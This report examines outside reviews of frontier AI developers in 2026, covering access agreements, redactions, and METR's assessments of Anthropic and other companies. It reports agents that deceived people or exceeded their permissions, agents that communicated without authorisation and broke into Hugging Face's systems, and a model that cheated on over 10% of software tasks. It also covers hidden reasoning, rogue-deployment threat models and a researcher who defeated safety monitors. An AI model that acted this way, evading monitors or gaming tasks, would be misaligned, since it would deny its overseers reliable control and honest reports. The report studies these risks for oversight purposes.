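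On 14 October 2026, METR proposed its own terms, asking developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters. For experiments on unreleased models, METR would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that this access includes the training code and the company's simulation tools.

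### The two agreements

Anthropic announced the next day that it is creating three tiers of access for reviewers. Reviewers in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, though Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the current review. Reviewers in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. They must accept certain redactions but can challenge them in public. Reviewers in the third tier have similar rights to publish and also get employee-like access. In October, METR was the only reviewer in this tier.

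OpenAI followed on 16 November with separate terms for each of its four assessors. METR can sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records from one large RL run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed. Transluce is to look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance. OpenAI says Goodfire will have "deep access" but gives little detail about what that means.

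Apollo has published the most about its terms with OpenAI, so the table compares them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| Point | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Models, safety practices and handling of risk | Four claims about subversion |
| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can use | Selected models, checkpoints, data, monitoring systems and records |
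| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI chooses the staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with others |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings | Two reports that include methods, conclusions and limitations |
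| Redactions | Narrowly defined categories, and METR can dispute them publicly | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect on its conclusions |

The details on staff come from UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* and Boise State Public Radio.

METR's access seems close to what AAL-2 requires. Apollo's access might be as deep for its four claims, but it doesn't cover the whole company.

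Anthropic's exclusion of model architecture could matter a great deal because some architectures might let a model reason in a form that people can't read, which researchers call neuralese. In METR's earlier assessment of four developers, all four said they did not use such architectures, according to Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter whose author ran that assessment. A reviewer who can't see the architecture has to rely on the company's statement. Anthropic could solve this by letting one METR employee inspect the architecture and publish only a yes or no answer on whether the model uses such an architecture.

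OpenAI has an unusual rule about publishing what its employees tell Apollo. thezvi quotes Apollo as saying it can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an employee tells Apollo that nobody reads the alerts on Sundays. Apollo could look for proof in the alert records, or ask OpenAI to confirm it. Checking the claim protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. But interviews are most useful for learning things that nobody wrote down, which are also the hardest to verify independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, readers can't tell whether it was wrong or merely embarrassing.

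### The dispute over access

The developers' concerns are reasonable. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that companies also fear evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its staff will remember what they learned at one company when they visit the other.

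Reviews also carry legal risks for developers. For example, a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues point out that as long as reviews are voluntary, only developers that let reviewers in take on such risks.

Other industries have found ways to share secrets with outsiders. In American patent cases, a company's opponents can read its source code on a secured computer in a lawyer's office, where they cannot take copies and someone logs every inspection. When METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring in the summer of 2026, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who used OpenAI's devices and never took them off the premises. Such measures protect files better than ideas. The best protection for ideas is probably a cooling-off period before a reviewer can join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues argue that reviewers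 could in some respects be a smaller risk than employees, who may be able to move to a competitor immediately.

Critics of OpenAI's agreements mostly compare them with Altman's September pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. thezvi welcomes the assessments because OpenAI allowed them voluntarily, but thinks they fall short of the pledge. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

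OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. It also presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, which requires independent assessment but not employee-like access.

The critics are right about the pledge, because a reviewer who can speak only to approved staff and can't read the company's messages has much less access than an employee. The assessments can still be useful, since Apollo will see training records and checkpoints that outsiders have rarely seen. The limits most hinder the search for problems that nobody thought to put in the agreement. To find those, a reviewer needs to read widely and talk to people who have no official reason to be on the approved list.

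### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers also need employees to feel safe talking to them, and OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni may have made employees feel less safe doing so. In its first statement, on 1 October 2026, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. Some of the work in question involved an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

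Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that people were losing the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning.

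Balesni said OpenAI told him that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. The researchers' open letter says he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material (Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). The three also denied being the source of a September article in The Information about security concerns at OpenAI (Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026)).

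OpenAI's research leaders answered on 9 October in a statement that Financial Express published in full. They said an investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They again denied that the three had lost their jobs for raising safety concerns, and said the company is very forgiving of good-faith mistakes. They did not say what the breach was, saying they generally keep employment matters private.

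Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR six weeks later, which counts against that fear, although the agreement was narrower than METR wanted. OpenAI may have evidence justifying the dismissals that it can't publish without exposing the same secrets, or it may have had a weak case and used confidentiality to hide it.

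An approved list clarifies who may talk to reviewers, but it doesn't help an employee who isn't on it and wants to report a problem before management hears about it. A developer could give all staff a short written list of what they must not tell reviewers, and promise not to punish them for sharing anything else. It could also let anyone request a private meeting with a reviewer. Charnock and colleagues add that the agreement can explicitly preserve whistleblowers' legal rights.

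### What a redaction does to a report

A redacted report can mislead readers even if every remaining sentence is true. Suppose a reviewer reports that Calder's monitor caught 96% of the escape attempts Calder's own engineers wrote but only 76% of those another team wrote. If Calder redacts the second result because it could help an attacker, readers will think the monitor catches 96% of attempts.

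A visible mark where a finding was removed helps readers, even if it shows only that something is missing. Suppose one review in five finds a serious flaw, and the developer removes half of these findings without leaving a mark. Out of 100 reports, 10 then omit a serious flaw that the reviewers found, and 80 come from reviews that found none. A reader who sees a report that lists no serious flaw should therefore put the chance that one was removed at 11% (10 in 90).

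If every removal leaves a mark, readers can trust a report that has no marks and mentions no flaw. A marked report is harder to interpret, because developers also redact harmless details. If they do so in 24 of the 80 sound reports, there is a 29% chance (10 in 34) that a serious flaw was redacted from a marked report that mentions none. Suspicion based on the marks alone would be unfair to the 24 developers with nothing serious to hide. The reviewer can clear them by stating that the missing material doesn't affect the conclusions. This statement gives readers most of what they need without revealing any secrets.

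A reviewer can usually disclose several other things safely:

- the category of the missing material, such as security or trade secrets
- whether they agree that it had to go
- which questions they could not answer, and who refused the access they needed
- how confident they are in each conclusion, based on everything they saw

The last of these lets a reviewer publish a conclusion without the evidence behind it. Readers then have to trust the reviewer, so the reviewer's independence matters more as more is redacted. A statement can also reveal too much. If METR wrote that a redaction hid a serious weakness in a company's monitoring, attackers would know where to look. It would make sense to delay publishing that statement until the company has repaired the weakness, with a deadline so the delay isn't indefinite.

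What reviewers could disclose varied in 2026. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report on its monitoring but had agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI redacted. METR's report on its assessment of four developers left out some context without marking each omission. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, and wrote that future assessments should have clearer disclosure standards (METR). A reader's comment beneath that report notes that the companies could have withdrawn silently at any time. If a company with bad results can do that, the published results will make the industry look better than it is.

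METR has also shown how reviewers can disclose what they did not check. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that Anthropic's report relied heavily on non-public evidence, and that METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. In its review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR tried to mark each conclusion that depended on non-public documents, written answers or interviews, so that readers could see which conclusions they could check themselves.

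Even when the public report is redacted, Brundage and colleagues would give the full text to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Calder's board would then see both test results and could ask why the public saw only one.

The hardest cases are trade secrets that are themselves dangerous, such as a new training method that makes a model's reasoning harder to read. METR's right to dispute redactions publicly helps because it makes doubtful redactions embarrassing. But METR can't reveal the redacted content, so the public can't judge who is right. An independent person with access to the full text could settle such disputes, as judges do when the parties in a lawsuit disagree about confidential documents.

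### Opening the research to everyone

One option is to let everyone see AI companies' research, rather than decide what a few reviewers may see. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the effects of advanced AI, proposes this in Plan A, its design for an agreement between the United States and China. Under "total research transparency", anyone could see nearly everything that a company's researchers can see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. Model weights, customer data and a few other sensitive things would stay protected.

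Planned Obsolescence, written after months of work under the current rules, finds this attractive. For the four-company assessment, METR had to show in advance that each question was closely tied to the risk of misalignment. It could ask about dangers it already had in mind, but could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail and then follow up on anything surprising. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them.

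Confidentiality also kept METR's staff from helping each other. For months, only a small group could discuss the companies' answers. The METR employee who tested Anthropic's monitors hid how the work was going from his manager for three weeks. Once METR could talk to a wider range of experts, the experts raised many points the small group had not considered. Reviewers who can't consult anyone are likely to miss things, even with good access.

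Openness would also bring in far more readers, including researchers at rival companies, who have the expertise and a strong motive to find fault. If 200 people read a plan and each has only a 1% chance of noticing a flaw, the chance that at least one does is 87%, though shared blind spots would lower that figure. Outsiders could check directly whether a company was following a rule, so regulators would not have to define every edge case in advance. Openness would also make it harder for a company to build a secret loyalty into a model that a government or an army relies on.

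The author concedes that companies would lose most of the value of their intellectual property and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Publishing training methods could also help reckless groups build dangerous models, unless an agreement controlled who could get the necessary chips. Plan A includes an agreement to regulate AI development jointly, but a company that published everything on its own would have no such protection.

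The author expects that the world will probably have to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors, and is enthusiastic about embedded assessments. A developer could still borrow part of the idea at much lower cost. It could let reviewers from different organisations discuss their findings under a shared confidentiality agreement, and publish old training records once they have lost their commercial value. At the pace of 2026, records might lose that value in only a year or so.

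## What have reviews of AI developers found so far?

By November 2026, outsiders had published a few substantial reviews of frontier developers, most of them by METR. These reviews covered models that already existed and were mostly in use, so none could have stopped a training run. The table lists the seven reviews in which METR judged how dangerous a company's models were or how fast its research was moving.

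| Subject | Published | What METR worked from | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review, written answers, one formal interview | Risk low, some arguments overconfident |
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Risk very low but not negligible, several claims weak |
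| Automated research, Anthropic's February 2026 report | May 2026 | The report, survey questions, a non-public supplement | Risk very low, but the report didn't establish it |
| AI agents inside four developers | May 2026 | Each company's best internal models and non-public information | Small rogue deployments plausible, highly robust ones not |
| Misalignment, Anthropic's August 2026 report | October 2026 | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Risk low, with doubts about the method |
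| Automated research, Anthropic's August 2026 report | November 2026 | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Risk low, warning threshold plausibly crossed |
| Speed of AI research at Anthropic | November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Progress about twice as fast as before |

### The pilot review of 2025

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would commit sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) described the report as practice for obligations it might later have under its own policy. The company argued that the risk was very low but not negligible. It examined nine ways sabotage could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It also argued more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex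 tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

METR worked on its review from 20 August to 28 October. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, and sample data from earlier tests. It also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny, a method it had first tried with OpenAI for GPT-5. One assumption was that nobody had penalised the model for writing down bad intentions in its reasoning. METR wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it completed only one such interview before publishing.

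The checklist led to the most useful finding. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. This raised the same worry as OpenAI's accidental grading of reasoning, and Anthropic revised sections of its report. The first answer was probably an honest mistake, and a reviewer who hadn't asked for details would have had no reason to doubt it.

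METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might have learned to conceal bad motives by something like instinct, without reasoning about concealment. Anthropic's tests might then show nothing. METR thought this unlikely, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9. Some of the final 12 were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more than 11 of the original 23. METR could not verify some things, including Anthropic's estimates of how much effective compute had grown between models.

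### What a reviewer's comments changed

METR published two reviews of the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, one covering the draft it first received and the other the revised draft. METR recommends that readers use the first review. Readers can compare the two to see how a developer responds to criticism, which is rarely possible.

Anthropic sent METR a draft of its sabotage risk report on 11 February 2026, METR replied with a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists the issues METR removed from its draft review as a result: two significant ones, six minor ones, and one that private answers had already settled. One significant issue was that Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning as the main possible source of dangerous goals, although earlier stages of training might also produce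 them. The other was that Anthropic had not made clear which abilities a model would need for sabotage. Most of the minor issues were gaps in the report's reasoning.

Six significant issues remained. Most required new evidence, which would have been hard to produce in the six days between METR's comments and Anthropic's revision. For example, METR expected that Opus 4.6 could recognise artificial test scenarios, so its good behaviour in them would mean little until someone studied how often it recognised them and how that affected its behaviour. Anthropic also had not directly measured how well the model could reason in ways people cannot read if it were trained hard to do so.

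METR rated 15 of Anthropic's claims in each review. Between the first and the second, it changed only one rating, moving from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's current training was relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals. Its overall conclusion stayed the same. The document improved over six days of revision, but the model and presumably the safeguards did not change.

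In its review, METR downgraded one issue from significant to minor after Anthropic described how it had scanned its RL tasks for incentives to seek power. The scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but people had checked those tasks and found that they didn't look worse than the rest. Some of METR's objections came from information missing from the report. This is a good reason to let authors reply before a reviewer publishes.

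In its private answers, Anthropic also told METR that its test of whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed had methodological flaws, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected flaws. METR was separately concerned about the model's behaviour because it had cheated in more than 10% of runs on a set of METR's long software tasks.

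METR also recommended changes to the safeguards, such as expanding the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 10% of use to nearly all of it. A third review six months later could show whether a company follows such advice, which can't be learned by comparing two drafts a few weeks apart.

### A survey of sixteen employees

METR's next review covered one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, on the danger that AI would automate research. The review took about nine weeks, from 6 March to publication in May. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher, and relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The lowest answer they could choose was that such a replacement was unlikely within three months, meaning a chance below 50%. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that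 someone who chose that answer could have believed the chance was anywhere from 0% to 50%.

Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them individually and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that 15 participants thought the chance was below 50% and one had not answered directly.

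METR had missed the miscount in its March review, where it wrote that all five had changed their answers and rated Anthropic's presentation of the survey as a minor issue. It caught the error only when the survey was the main evidence under review. This is one small case, but it fits the finding from medical journals that reviewers with a narrow task catch things that general readers miss.

METR again published two versions of its review. In the second, it removed its discussion of the miscount and one minor issue because it expected Anthropic to correct both. Someone who read only the second version would have little idea that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR again recommends the original.

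METR's verdict was harsher than the earlier ones. METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because its own tests and months of public use had given no sign that Opus 4.6 could automate research in an important field.

METR also objected that Anthropic had ruled out only full automation. Research could still speed up enormously if AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. This flaw didn't change the verdict in May, because Opus 4.6 couldn't do all that work either, but six months later the issue had become the central question.

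### Reviewing an argument and building one

A reviewer who examines a developer's argument starts from claims and evidence that the developer selected. The danger may still be small if the argument fails, as with the survey, and even a sound argument may leave out another danger. To judge how much danger there is, the reviewer has to build their own assessment, which means choosing the question, collecting evidence and defending a conclusion. This takes more time and access. The new assessment will also contain mistakes, so it needs a review too.

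In its *Frontier Risk Report*, published on 19 May 2026, METR examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March could have started a rogue deployment, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR divided the question into means, motive and opportunity. Agents lack the means if their model is too weak, the motive if it is well-behaved, and the opportunity if monitoring is good.

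On means, METR found that agents could finish some software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, when progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth. On motive, agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or appear to finish. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. On opportunity, monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied and it could be disabled or fooled.

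METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. OpenAI's agents began communicating without authorisation that same month and broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. METR was right that the risk was growing, but OpenAI could not have known from a general warning which of its tests to stop.

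An assessment like this covers a whole company, including models the public has never seen, and can be repeated on a schedule. It still depends on the companies' goodwill. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships affected its judgements. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its conclusions.

### Anthropic's August 2026 report

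Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request an outside review of a risk report. It had not requested one when Anthropic published the August 2026 report, and thezvi thought it should at least do so next time. METR later reviewed two sections of the report under its own arrangements with the company, when the models described in the report had existed for months.

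The first of these is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's staff worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarizes the result as METR questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low.

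The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was published on 5 November and went much deeper. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. It also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

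*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that an overall factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. The public statement was not false, but readers would hardly have guessed how close Anthropic was to its own threshold, and only someone with access to both versions could have noticed the difference.

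METR published its own estimate the same day. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent about 11 weeks with internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and wrote a report of roughly 100 pages. Its main conclusion was that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought most of the acceleration probably came from using AI for research. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted people and rarely made important contributions alone. In May, METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking this possibility.

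This assessment was difficult even with good access. METR looked for bottlenecks that might stop further acceleration, such as a shortage of data or computing power, and changed its view several times as it received more detailed information. It found no significant bottlenecks but was not confident about this. A team with two weeks instead of eleven might have stopped at one of the earlier conclusions.

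METR relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers, probably the company's best-informed people on the subject, to collect data, do analysis and comment on the work. This must have saved weeks, but it also gave METR some of Anthropic's assumptions. Even so, the result was less comfortable for Anthropic than the company's own public report, and thezvi writes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. Neither its reliance on Anthropic's researchers nor its own expectations seem to have determined what METR found.

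Outsiders can't check the answer very well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged this drawback but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full statement, in which he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic would soon publish where it stood relative to its policy. Five days later, the company announced that it had met the threshold. METR's review may have hastened the announcement, but Anthropic was already preparing its own analysis, so outsiders can't tell how much difference the review made.

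The record contains much less about biological weapons. SecureBio's pilot review of the chapter on them was still under way when Anthropic described it in October. METR did not review the equivalent sections of the February report, and it acknowledged that it lacks expertise in the area.

### Attacks on monitors and a cancelled release

The most concrete findings came from exercises in which researchers tried to defeat a company's monitoring. Whether a monitor raises an alert is easier to settle than whether a model has hidden goals, and engineers can test the repair. At Anthropic, a METR researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But they would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered his notes and brainstorming, so METR judged that the models of the time would have found it very hard to do the same. Anthropic has since fixed some of the weaknesses,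 according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR and Redwood also found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring.

The clearest case of a check stopping a deployment was an internal one. In November 2026, after internal testing, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI's staff had access to the model before the public did and could take their results directly to the people deciding on the release, so the chance of acting on the finding, one of the terms in the break-even formula, was high. By contrast, METR's reviews of Anthropic mostly arrived weeks or months after people had started using the models.

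The decision is good evidence that insiders can catch a serious problem and that OpenAI will sometimes give up a release because of one. It doesn't show how often insiders catch such problems. OpenAI judged its own model by its own standards, and outsiders don't know how many models with similar faults it has released. The check also came too late to prevent any harm from training or internal use.

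### What came to light only after an accident

Several serious gaps were discovered, or received proper attention, only when something went wrong. These included OpenAI's unmonitored workloads and the unintended internet access in Anthropic's evaluation. METR had not raised the possibility of such access in its March and May reviews of Anthropic.

Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment risk in August after cyber incidents. All of them happened in a part of its systems where monitoring sampled only 0.2% of activity, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. If three harmful sessions occurred there, monitoring would have about a 0.6% chance of sampling at least one. METR had urged Anthropic in March to monitor more, but its advice concerned Claude Code, so Anthropic might have missed these incidents even if it had followed that advice.

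By contrast, METR found the pressure on Opus 4's reasoning and the miscounted survey answer without an accident to reveal them. In both cases, it asked how Anthropic knew that a specific statement was true. The accidents happened in areas that the companies' arguments barely mentioned. Reviewing arguments seems to be a decent way to find weak steps in them, but a poor way to find problems they barely mention, such as a test machine connected to the internet.

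### Why is the verdict always "low"?

In all five reviews of Anthropic's own arguments, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found fault with much of the reasoning. One explanation is that the risk really was low. METR had its own evidence, including tests and the absence of major incidents after weeks or months of public use. This explanation is fairly convincing for the models up to Opus 4.6. But the verdicts depended heavily on what those models could not do, and that support gets weaker with each new model. The faults in the reasoning therefore matter more over time, because a bad argument that the risk is low will still look acceptable after the risk has risen.

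The scope of the question also made agreement easy. METR was judging whether a model might contribute to a catastrophe, so a developer could have a very damaging accident without proving METR's judgment wrong. The Hugging Face breach was such an accident, though at a different company. A board would be wrong to read "low risk" as a promise of no serious incidents.

The five reviews are also a selected sample. Anthropic volunteered for all of them and had at least an informal say over publication in most. Suppose one report in five deserved a damning review, and a company allowed such reviews to appear only a quarter as often as favourable ones. About 6% of published reviews would then be damning, and the chance of seeing none in five would be 74%, compared with 33% without selection. Because one organisation reviewed one company five times, the real reviews are not independent, so they are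 even weaker evidence about the industry than five separate cases would be.

METR's wider work has the same limitation. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on model evaluations, 12 of them done in partnership with a developer. The three done without company involvement all covered models from DeepSeek or Qwen, Chinese developers that publish their models' weights. A company that keeps its weights private can largely decide how closely outsiders examine a model before release.

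Selection probably doesn't explain the content of the reviews, since Anthropic let METR say publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and, later, that its public report understated the acceleration. The models reviewed most likely did pose little catastrophic risk, but this is probably very weak evidence about developers who have never published an argument about their models' risks or invited anyone to criticise one.

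### Why there is no detection rate yet

Nobody knows how many serious errors these reviews could have found, and METR's lists of issues can't be used to work it out. The lists contain disagreements about evidence and reasoning. Some were resolved after a private explanation, and METR did not think any of the rest overturned a main conclusion.

The absence of a catastrophe is also only weak evidence that reviewers were right to call the risk "low". If each of five models had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be a 99.5% chance that none of them did. If each had a 5% chance, a rating of "low" would be badly wrong, but there would still be a 77% chance of no catastrophe.

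Anthropic has part of what it needs for a capture-recapture estimate, because both an internal team and METR reviewed the two sabotage reports. But METR received a draft of the internal review each time, and in 2025 it did so near the start of its own work. An estimate from the two lists would therefore probably be too low. Anthropic could fix this with almost no effort by withholding the internal review until METR has submitted its own list.

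The cases so far can't show what share of serious flaws reviewers catch. METR found two errors by asking questions, and accidents exposed three gaps, but a 40% catch rate calculated from these would be meaningless. One of METR's two finds was a miscounted survey answer, hardly a serious error, and two of the three gaps were probably outside what METR had agreed to examine. Calculating a usable rate would require a record, for each serious flaw discovered later, of whether any reviewer had looked at that part of the company, what they could see, and what they wrote about it.

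## What do governments require or propose?

Anthropic chose to let METR review it. No US law yet in force requires a developer to admit an outside reviewer, and neither the EU nor any US state requires an outsider to approve a training plan before training begins. Several proposals from 2026 would go further, and they differ mainly in what happens when a reviewer objects or doesn't finish in time.

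### The law in December 2026

| Rule | Who reviews | When | Does it cover training? | Who can block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer, usually with outside evaluators; the European Commission can also check | Before release in the EU, with later updates | Partly, for models meant for the EU market | The Commission, within the EU |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | At release, with regular summaries on internal use | It covers internal use, but not the decision to train | Nobody |
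| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The developer | Much as in California | Much as in California | Nobody |
| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | An auditor the developer hires | Once a year | Only as far as the developer's own framework does | Nobody |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No | Nobody, under the order itself |

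The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing, has this risk. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. It can also have independent experts evaluate a model, and can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

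Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test a model, in addition to testing it themselves, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they searched early and found nobody qualified. There are so few qualified evaluators that the second exception could apply often. The Act applies only to models that a developer places on the EU market. The research model behind the Hugging Face breach was never meant for release, so it probably fell outside these rules.

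California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and send the state summaries of how they assessed risk from internal use. They must disclose how far they relied on outside evaluators but don't have to use any. New York's amended RAISE Act follows the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York initially passed an audit requirement, but negotiators removed it after months of heavy influence from industry, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

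Illinois kept its audit requirement and became the first state to require yearly outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the auditor must get all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The auditor checks whether the company substantially followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass.

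The penalties in Illinois are small. Latham & Watkins (2026), another law firm, puts the maximum at $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. At the earlier figure of $3.6m a day for a delayed training run, a $1m penalty equals the cost of about seven hours' delay.

California has regulated the auditors instead. Under two laws from September 2026, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law must register by 2029 and can't audit their own earlier work. Organisations that meet higher standards can apply to become government-approved independent verification organisations (IVOs). Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) notes that neither law requires a developer to get an audit. Nine days after signing the laws, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an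 order that told officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing IVOs inside frontier companies.

At the federal level, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to design a voluntary scheme for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models qualify. Developers can then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval. The White House Accord that followed in September is also voluntary.

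The White House finished the scheme by early August but kept it confidential. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say whether a review took place.

### GPT-5.6 and the thirty-day window

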